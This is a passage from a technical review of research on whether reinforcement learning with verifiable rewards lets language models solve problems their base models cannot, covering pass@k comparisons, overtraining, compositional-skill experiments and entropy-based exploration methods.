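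A cleaner comparison used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. None of the problems were in the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the trained models. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters passed the test for a crossing, gaining 7.6 and 11.4 points over their base models at k = 1 but losing 2.0 and 2.1 points at k = 128. Of two models with 7 billion parameters, one stayed ahead of its base at every k up to 128, and the other was level with its base at k = 128. The models differed in training as well as size, so size may not explain the different results.

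Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A version trained by imitating worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which fits what Yue and colleagues found with distillation.

The result may also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. On grade-school problems, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that pass@32 fell when reinforcement learning followed training on worked solutions, but rose when the researchers applied it directly to a model from pretraining. However, testing only up to 32 attempts could miss a later crossing, since many of the curves that Yue and colleagues measured crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

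### Problems that become stuck on one wrong answer

The average loss in Yang's cleaner comparison was about two points, but results on individual problems changed much more. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Yang found the same contrast in each half of the attempts, so chance can't explain it.

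Training made most hard problems easier. Among problems that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the trained models were typically two to seven times as likely to succeed on the ones they could still solve. The trained models solved fewer problems than the base model when given many attempts because their success rate fell to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved.

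On these problems, the trained models nearly always finished their reasoning and gave an answer in the right format, but they gave the same wrong answer each time. This was often the base model's most common wrong answer too. When Yang started the trained models with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, they still failed to solve most of the problems, so a single bad choice at the beginning can't be the whole explanation.

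Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, expects trained models to lose the ability to solve some problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The base model can solve these problems given 256 attempts, but they often produce no reward in training, so interference from easier problems may remove the rare solution before it is rewarded.

### Overtraining on solved problems

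Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but argue that training does teach models to solve new problems. They attribute the fall to needless practice on problems already solved, which causes losses elsewhere that outweigh these gains.

Their argument starts from the value of improving a single problem. Differentiating the formula for pass@k with respect to p, the chance of success per attempt, gives

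d/dp [ 1 − (1 − p)^k ] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This is how fast pass@k rises as p increases. For k = 256, the derivative is 256 at p = 0, but at p = 1/8 it is

256 × (7/8)^255 ≈ 0.0000000000004

Training commonly uses eight attempts per problem, so the lowest nonzero success rate it can measure is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is about one part in 700 trillion below 1. More practice on such a problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It can still make other solutions rarer, for the reasons given in the previous section.

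One success in eight doesn't prove that p is 1/8, since a model with p = 0.01 would get at least one success in about 8% of groups. Chen and colleagues allow for this by starting with every value of p equally likely and updating on the eight results. The expected derivative is still much larger after no successes (8.73) than after one (0.27) or after two or more (less than 0.01). In a set of very hard problems, p would be near zero far more often than under this assumption, so one success would be weaker evidence that p is well above zero.

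A group with no successes is also ambiguous, because the model may only need more attempts. If it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 66% of groups of eight will contain no successes, even though 256 attempts would almost certainly produce one. Training on problems that look unsolved therefore includes many that the model could already solve with more attempts.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of these problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0%. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and a set of olympiad problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth epoch would have kept nearly all the improvement in pass@1 and avoided this loss.

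### New successes hidden by larger losses

Across three test sets, the base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in the total number of problems solved can therefore hide real progress.

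Some of the 38 gains are probably luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to appear before or after training. Only three of the 38 problems had five or more successes after training. For one problem chosen in advance, five successes have about a 3% chance of all coming after training, but a few such cases are to be expected among hundreds of problems. The evidence for the losses is much stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

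Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight current attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both harder test sets. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger when those problems had higher success rates.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it would learn nothing from groups in which every attempt failed. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failed attempt a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. These updates made the sampled wrong answers less likely, so the rise in pass@256 may come from a wider search and not from learning a new method. The rise still shows that reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves within 256 attempts.

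The proposed training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem using the derivative above, with k = 16. Problems with no successes in eight attempts get the most weight, those with one to three get less, and those with four or more get none. The method also gives successful attempts 0.3 times their usual reward but keeps the full penalty for failures.

On the 2025 AIME, the gated model reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to 19, 16 and 14 solved problems, and Chen and colleagues trained each version once. On the three larger test sets, gating kept pass@256 about level with the base model:

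| Test set | Base model | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| 500 competition problems | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 675 olympiad problems | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 272 Minerva problems | 80.9% | 81.1% |

The gated model also improved pass@1 on all four test sets, though slightly less than GRPO did on the AIME, the olympiad problems and the 500 competition problems. These results are good evidence that training can raise accuracy without reducing the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. The evidence that training can increase that number comes mainly from three AIME problems.

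Zhou's remedy is almost the reverse, applying ordinary GRPO to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it only penalises the model for moving away from the base. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with GRPO. Chen and colleagues blame updates on solved problems for the decline at many attempts, but Zhou's method keeps most of those updates and still reduces the decline. Practice on solved problems may be harmful mainly when nothing preserves the model's ability to solve the others.

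### What pass@k measures

Lucky guesses can distort these comparisons. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing has a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a set of probability problems that have only 30 different answers among them. A base model solved every problem in the set when given 8,192 attempts at each.

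However, most of the evidence suggests luck is not the main explanation. Yue and colleagues checked answers by hand and found valid reasoning behind most rare successes, and *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar result from its own inspection of answers. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then

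pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

The weight in this formula is the same expression that Chen and colleagues obtained as a derivative. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds, and hardly measures how reliably it does.

On five kinds of problem that differed from the training examples, the model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts before GRPO training, and 22.7% after. The share it solved in at least four-fifths of its attempts rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. This matters to someone who needs one dependable answer, but a mathematician with a proof checker can use a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts, because the checker will identify the correct proof.

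Learning the expected answer format can also look like a gain in mathematical ability. Du and colleagues scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model once requiring the expected format and once accepting a correct answer in any format. Brief training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics. Format errors make training look more useful at small k because they lower the base model's score. With many attempts, the base model is likely to get the format right at least once.

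A limit on the length of attempts can hide a trained model's loss at large k or create one. Yang tested DeepScaleR, one of the two 1.5-billion-parameter models that lost ground at large k, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's attempts and 12.2% of the trained model's, and their curves didn't cross. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing was significant only at 32,000. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit instead cut off the trained models more often than the base model and put them behind at every k, while an 8,000-token limit showed no significant loss.

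The sampling settings penalise a confident model by making its less likely tokens even rarer or removing them. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.6, the second token's chance falls to about 9%. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the same temperature raises the first token above 97%, and a top-p of 0.95 then removes the second. The model can never produce the second token at that point in its answer, however many attempts it gets, although it still gives that token a probability of 10%. Yue, Yang, Chen, Zhou and their colleagues all used these settings.

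Yue and colleagues checked part of this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. A higher temperature makes every token less predictable, including those in routine calculations, so it can't restore rare ideas without adding mistakes elsewhere. The sampling settings probably exaggerate the loss, but they don't explain all of it.

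### The decisions that training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the words at which a trained model's choices begin to matter. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a version of that model trained with GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers built a hybrid that runs both models at every token. When both models have the same most likely next token, the hybrid samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most likely token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the hybrid reached 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the improvement from training. One different word can change everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

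The trained model almost always began with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the improvement. The later choices contributed more, but only when the trained model made them. When the researchers kept the same opening but used the base model's own first choice at each disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%.

In successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the trained model's changes were ordinary differences in wording. Others made the model stop and check its work. In one answer, the trained model added "Wait" after a total, and the text then checked for double counting. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed places cut pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on where the model pauses.

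Zhang and colleagues also tested whether making the base model produce its most likely answers more often, without training, gave the same benefit. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The result counts against the simplest version of the sharpening account, in which training only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. A reward for correct answers can also favour an unlikely correct answer over a likely wrong one.

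With more attempts, the hybrid overtook both models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combined models' lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but their lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Having the trained model write 92% of the answers and the base model write the rest scored only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining the models within each answer. An 8-billion-parameter pair ranked in the same order at 256 attempts.

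In these tests, the trained model had learned useful choices but used them within a narrower range of answers. Its own pass@256 didn't reflect how useful those choices were. The hybrid's results don't prove that it found any solution the base model couldn't, and each attempt takes more compute because it runs two models.

### What each side can still claim

For several open models, long training on a fixed set of problems often improves accuracy but reduces the number of problems the model solves when given hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues observed. Yang found the same in new training runs, and Chen and colleagues counted four problems lost for every one gained. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that continued reinforcement learning steadily adds new abilities.

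The broader claim, that the base model sets an upper limit on what a trained model can solve, is much less well supported. The drop in problems solved with many attempts was small or absent for some models, grew with longer training, and shrank when researchers changed the training problems. The studies also covered only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

The tests also left limited room for trained models to show a gain, because the base models already solved between half and nearly all of the problems within 256 attempts. The results are weaker evidence about problems like the earlier 20-step example, which a base model would solve about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate per step from 50% to 90%, the model would solve that problem in 12% of attempts without having learned any new step.

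For a model that is still training, the values of k below the crossing matter most. A group usually contains 8 or 16 attempts, and trained models are generally ahead at those values of k, so they earn their first reward on a hard problem sooner than the base model would. The losses at larger k matter when the only successful method is very rare. A better test of whether training can go beyond the base model would use problems on which the base model's chance of success is known to be practically zero.

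## The case that training finds strategies the starting model could not reach

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all ten right about 6 times in a million (0.3^10), so it would almost certainly fail all of 1,024 attempts. Now suppose training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step. The model then solves the ten-step problem in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10), using only steps it could sometimes get right before training.

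Training can start because short problems are much easier to solve by chance than long ones. With a 30% chance of getting each step right, the model solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, so about half of all groups of eight attempts contain a success. Rewarding those successes makes the model better at the individual steps, and it then begins to earn reward on longer problems too, without ever having to solve a ten-step problem by luck.

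Researchers who think reinforcement learning can teach new abilities often accept that training amplifies what the base model already does, but argue that amplifying the parts can produce whole solutions the base model would almost never write. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) write in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that studies such as Yue and colleagues' could easily miss this effect because their base models left little for training to add.

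### An artificial language with known rules

Nobody can list everything in a commercial language model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether a method that appears after reinforcement learning is new. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small symbolic language and training a model from scratch only on it.

The language has 20 letters, and its rules allow each letter to expand into one of up to three strings. No two rules produce the same string, so a string can contract back into only one letter. In one version, a expands to qs, q to nd and s to iq. The word ndiq therefore contracts back to a in three steps:

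ndiq → qiq → qs → a

During pretraining, the model saw random chains of single expansions and contractions with no target. For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a letter several times, and the model had to contract the result back to that letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps had the right format, followed on from one another and ended in the original letter. The reward did not depend on whether each step obeyed the rules, so an invalid shortcut could also earn a reward of 1.

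The model could write at most 256 tokens per attempt. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit on level 1, but it is one step too long on level 2, and each further level adds another step. Above level 1, the model therefore needs shortcuts. Two kinds are valid: macro contractions, which do several successive steps at once (such as qiq → a), and parallel contractions, which do independent steps at once (such as ndiq → qs). The pretraining data contained neither kind.

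Before reinforcement learning, the model solved few problems above level 1, even with many attempts. The figures come from 16 problems per level:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After training with GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3.

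At first, successful answers mostly applied one rule at a time. The first shortcut, macro contractions, began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, it had built up a stock of macros and mostly reused those instead of relying on new lucky guesses.

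The model could start learning on the easier levels. Level 1 needs no shortcuts, so the model could earn reward there by getting better at single contractions. On levels 2 and 3, saving a step or two was enough to bring a solution within the limit. During training, the researchers sampled only from the model's five most likely tokens at each point, so every token in a shortcut must have been fairly likely by the time the model first wrote it.

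The problems in this experiment were hard because of the length limit. With a longer limit, the model could in principle solve every problem by applying rules it already knew, one at a time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can create much shorter procedures from known rules, but not that it can reach answers those rules could never produce.

### Why selection mattered more than the amount of exploration

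Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts from the model and trains it to imitate only the successful ones. Both methods used the same problems, group size and drift penalty. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems.

The imitating model tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. The GRPO model found more valid shortcuts and wrote far fewer invalid ones, so the difference was not simply that it tried more.

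GRPO can filter out bad steps because it also learns from failures. In a group of G attempts with n successes, suppose a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the update, GRPO makes that step more or less likely in proportion to

√(n(G − n)) · ( k₊/n − k₋/(G − n) )

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and in both failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so the model learns the shortcut along with the useful steps around it.

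With unlimited samples and very small updates, imitation and GRPO would push the model in the same direction, which may be why imitation worked well early on. GRPO's advantage comes from repeated training on small samples, where successful answers often include bad steps by chance.

Once the model was already producing many shortcuts, its progress depended more on keeping the right ones than on trying more. Exploration still mattered, because both methods could learn only from shortcuts the model had written.

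### What pretraining had to supply

The researchers also varied the pretraining data, using a weight ρ that made contractions more likely whenever the rules allowed one. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, and all four are equally weighted before ρ is applied, the chance of choosing the contraction is 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4. A higher ρ produces more contractions and more runs of consecutive contractions.

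Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably learned macro or parallel contractions, while a higher ρ made both appear earlier and more often. To test whether the number of contractions alone explained this, the researchers made a control dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as the one trained at ρ = 1.

The base model therefore needed practice at following one contraction with another, as well as knowledge of the individual rules. It had never seen a macro that combined contractions, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning built something new, but its need for that practice also shows how much the result depended on pretraining.

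### A test with Boolean circuits

A model trained from scratch on 20 letters might memorise useful strings. To test whether a pretrained language model could learn more general shortcuts, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of logical operations with unfamiliar symbols, then taught the model what each symbol meant and how to remove one operation at a time. After that, they used GRPO to reward correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

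Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be solved one step at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits on the four harder levels. A program checked every step of these solutions and found no invalid steps, and each solution used at least one macro.

The next table shows how often the model applied four such shortcuts correctly on new circuits. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit.

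| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model can't have memorised fixed strings. It also learned the third shortcut without needing it in training. Like the first two, that shortcut removes a part that always has the same value, since Y ⊕ Y is always false. The model never used the fourth shortcut, which relies on a different kind of simplification.

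### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

The model first learned each function separately by imitating correct worked examples. During reinforcement learning, it saw only the function names and earned reward for a correct final string. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others. A level 3 problem applies three functions in a row.

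Training on single functions raised accuracy on level 1 to about 90% but left it near zero from level 3 upwards. Training that included two-function problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on level 3 and from 1% to 15% on level 4. Rejection fine-tuning on the two-function problems never raised level 3 accuracy above 2.6%.

On the easy problems (levels 1 and 2), the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as it did in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On the hard problems (level 5), the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. An average over both kinds of problem could hide the gain on the hard ones.

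The model's errors also changed. Before this training, more than half of its answers to level 3 problems ignored the need to apply several functions. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

Some of this skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills by imitation solved 17% of three-number puzzles. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on the string problems alone. A model with the string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

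Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already be able to combine functions, in which case training would only bring out that ability. Llama was pretrained on a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions. Its first round of training here also used only single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after applying one function.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of numbers. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on problems with three to five parts when it had first imitated solutions to two-part problems, but brought no improvement when it had practised only the separate skills.

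The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-function problems, which their starting model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems that had at least three parts, where a model that had never combined skills would have had few successes to learn from. The models also differed in size, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the starting problems.

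Other studies support parts of both accounts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces new combinations only if the base model has mastered the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds, on data-structure problems, that practising the separate skills isn't enough without some combined problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses almost the same string functions as Yuan and colleagues, also reports large gains on combinations that never appeared in training.

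Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the order of calculations in a model's answers to Countdown puzzles. Training helped the model solve puzzles with more numbers and use arrangements of calculations it had not practised. But the model learned to split a puzzle into two equal parts well before it learned to build long chains in which each calculation depends on the next.

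### Longer training

ProRL (2025) argued that prolonged training can help a model solve problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. The training started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. To preserve variety over a long run, the method penalized drift from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference model.

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, one version of ProRL gained 48 questions, 39 outside mathematics and 9 in mathematics. It lost 113 outside mathematics and 62 in mathematics.

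The clearest gains were on logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier version of ProRL solved more than its base model on three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring the points of a network, at every number of attempts they tested. On a harder set of colouring puzzles, it solved 96% in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

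Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have produced the gains by making the model better at coordinating steps it could already do some of the time, as in the ten-step example, or by teaching it to write answers in a form that the checker accepts. ProRL had trained on this collection of puzzles and usually used the expected format, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues corrected for many of these formatting differences before scoring, but some may have remained.

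Longer training doesn't guarantee such gains. When Wu and colleagues trained a similar 1.5-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO, the share of olympiad problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps, as the overtraining account would predict. ProRL's gains may therefore depend as much on its choice of problems and its measures to preserve variety as on the length of training.

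### Agents that search for information

A search agent can benefit from training in another way, because one search can reveal what to search for next. *KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks AI Research, describes a search agent based on the open language model GLM 4.5 Air. In each round of training, the developers generated questions, sampled eight attempts at each, and kept only the questions that had both successful and failed attempts.

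One version trained for three rounds on questions that call for a written report on biomedical research. The score for each report was the share of expected facts it contained, and the average on 65 test questions rose from 66.0% to 85.0%. The best of two attempts after training also scored higher on average than the best of 16 attempts before training.

The developers conclude that the trained model can solve some problems in two attempts when the base model can't solve them in 16. The scores don't show this directly, because a higher average may come from more complete reports on questions the base model could already partly answer. Sixteen attempts is also few compared with the number that base models needed to catch up in the mathematics experiments.

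A second KARL experiment used questions with a single correct answer. Of the questions in the training set that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once but not every time. The developers had excluded these questions from training, so the model did not just learn their answers. But a model with a 5% chance per attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the base model would have solved some of these questions if it had tried again. Almost no questions moved the other way, and none went from always solved to never solved.

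Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether such gains carry over to mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions that required searching for information, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 problems of three kinds:

| Type of problem | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
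| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues call the gain on dependent searches substantial and the gain on independent ones small, but the numbers are the same for both. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is the stronger result. A model that imitated expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the problems with dependent searches, fewer than the base model.

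Practice at searching did not help this model solve more mathematics problems. The 200 training questions included no mathematics, so this result doesn't show what training on mathematics would do. The trained agent improved mainly at using the information it found, rather than at choosing what to search for. Those gains may not transfer to mathematics, because the missing idea for an open problem can't be looked up.

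### Three meanings of a new ability

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as new. In the weakest sense, an ability is new if the base model never shows it within a stated number of attempts. All the studies above use some version of this test. This test can't show that the base model's chance of success is zero. If n attempts all fail, we can be about 95% confident only that the chance is below 3/n.

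For a single problem with 1,024 failures, that limit is about 0.3%. Across all 16 problems on level 4 of the letter experiment, the limit on the average success rate is about one in 5,500. Solving the ten-step problem would almost certainly count as new by this test, even though the base model could solve it in principle. But the difference between a success rate of 6 in a million and zero matters little in practice to someone who can make only a thousand attempts.

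A stronger claim is that the trained model has combined known parts into a procedure the base model never used. The letter and circuit experiments support this well, because the researchers knew what they had taught the model and checked every step. The main limitation is that they designed the tasks to be solvable with those parts, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning may not divide so neatly into parts.

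*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of new three-part problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Models without this practice could already solve many of the three-part problems, so the result shows that training helped them combine known skills, but not that it found a previously unreachable solution.

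*OMEGA* (2025) reports weaker results for mathematics. Models trained on two separate skills often solved more than 69% of problems that used one skill alone, but improved much less on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when the test problems required a strategy different from those used in training.

A useful definition of a new ability is a method that the base model neither had nor could reliably build from what it knew, and that training would have to supply. A stricter definition would require that the ability was impossible for the base model, but almost nothing qualifies if impossible means a probability of exactly zero.

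Krishnamurthy and colleagues came close to testing this. Their arithmetic problems could be solved forwards, by applying each operation in order, or backwards, by starting from the result and undoing each one. Some models imitated only one method and others imitated both, before reinforcement learning on longer problems:

| Methods seen beforehand | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
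| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The models that had seen both methods quickly learned which to use for each kind of problem, but those that had seen only the forward method never learned the backward one. On problems that suited working backwards, their accuracy went from 10.7% to 11.0%, hardly better than guessing one of the 11 possible answers. Most of their rewards on these problems may have come from lucky guesses, which would have taught them nothing about the backward method.

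These failures don't prove that reinforcement learning can never supply a missing method, since the models were small and the training runs short. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) states that it is still unclear to what extent models can learn completely new skills this way. In general mathematics, it is also hard to tell a new method from a new combination of existing ideas. A researcher can list the rules of an artificial language, but nobody has a complete list of the mathematical ideas a large pretrained model could combine.

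## Changing the training signal to keep exploration alive

Plain GRPO gives a correct answer the same reward no matter how often the model has written it before, and it gives a failed attempt no reward for trying something new. Many researchers have tried to correct this by changing the reward or the update rule while keeping the same training problems.

### Entropy bonuses

A traditional remedy adds the policy's entropy to the objective:

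E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H

Here H is the average entropy of the next-token distribution and α is a small weight, often around 0.01. A fall in entropy now lowers the objective unless reward rises enough to offset it.

The trouble is that entropy doesn't distinguish sensible alternatives from nonsense. Suppose a model gives its favourite token a probability of 90%. If the other 10% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it goes in equal shares to 100,000 nonsense tokens, the entropy is

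0.47 + 0.1 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 2.1 bits

The bonus for the nonsense is more than four times as large. Even a small chance of nonsense at each token does damage, because an answer has many tokens. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one nonsense token.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, make this objection and add another. Long answers contain many connecting and formatting words, and changing one rarely leads to a different solution. A uniform bonus encourages variety in these words as much as in the words that could take the solution in another direction.

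Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an entropy bonus, and it averaged 47.8% accuracy on six test sets, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. But after about 400 steps, its entropy rose out of control and its answers grew much longer. Its pass@32 on the 2024 AIME was 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the same table gives this model a lower score with 16 attempts than with 8, which is impossible if both scores come from the same set of answers.

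Tuning α doesn't solve the problem. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) tried several values for each model and task and reported only the best. For Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the bonus raised pass@16 on competition mathematics from 42.6% to 44.0% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.9%.

### Asymmetric clipping

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, popularised a simpler change. It raises GRPO's limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28% per batch, so that rare tokens are held back less, and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. A token that reaches the upper limit in every batch then needs 16 batches to rise from 1% to 50%, instead of 22.

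Xu and colleagues found that most of the updates blocked by the upper limit would have raised entropy. Loosening the limit allows more of these updates and adds no computation. In their tests, it raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 49.8%. However, entropy still swung up and down, and pass@32 on the 2024 AIME was 57.7%, slightly below GRPO's.

They got similar accuracy without any limit by making one update per batch instead of eight. This version of GRPO averaged 50.1% and reached a pass@32 of 61.3%, although its entropy still collapsed to almost zero. It also used a higher learning rate, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. Still, it beat two models with higher entropy on both average accuracy and pass@32, so higher entropy alone doesn't reliably show that a remedy works.

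### Controls for particular tokens

Newer methods try to raise entropy only where it might help. Xu and colleagues' method, on-policy entropy flow optimization or OPEFO, first estimates how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy. If the increases in a batch add up to I and the decreases to D, it calculates

λ = (D − I) / (D + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. With D = 3 and I = 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. Entropy then stays roughly level, and every update keeps its original direction.

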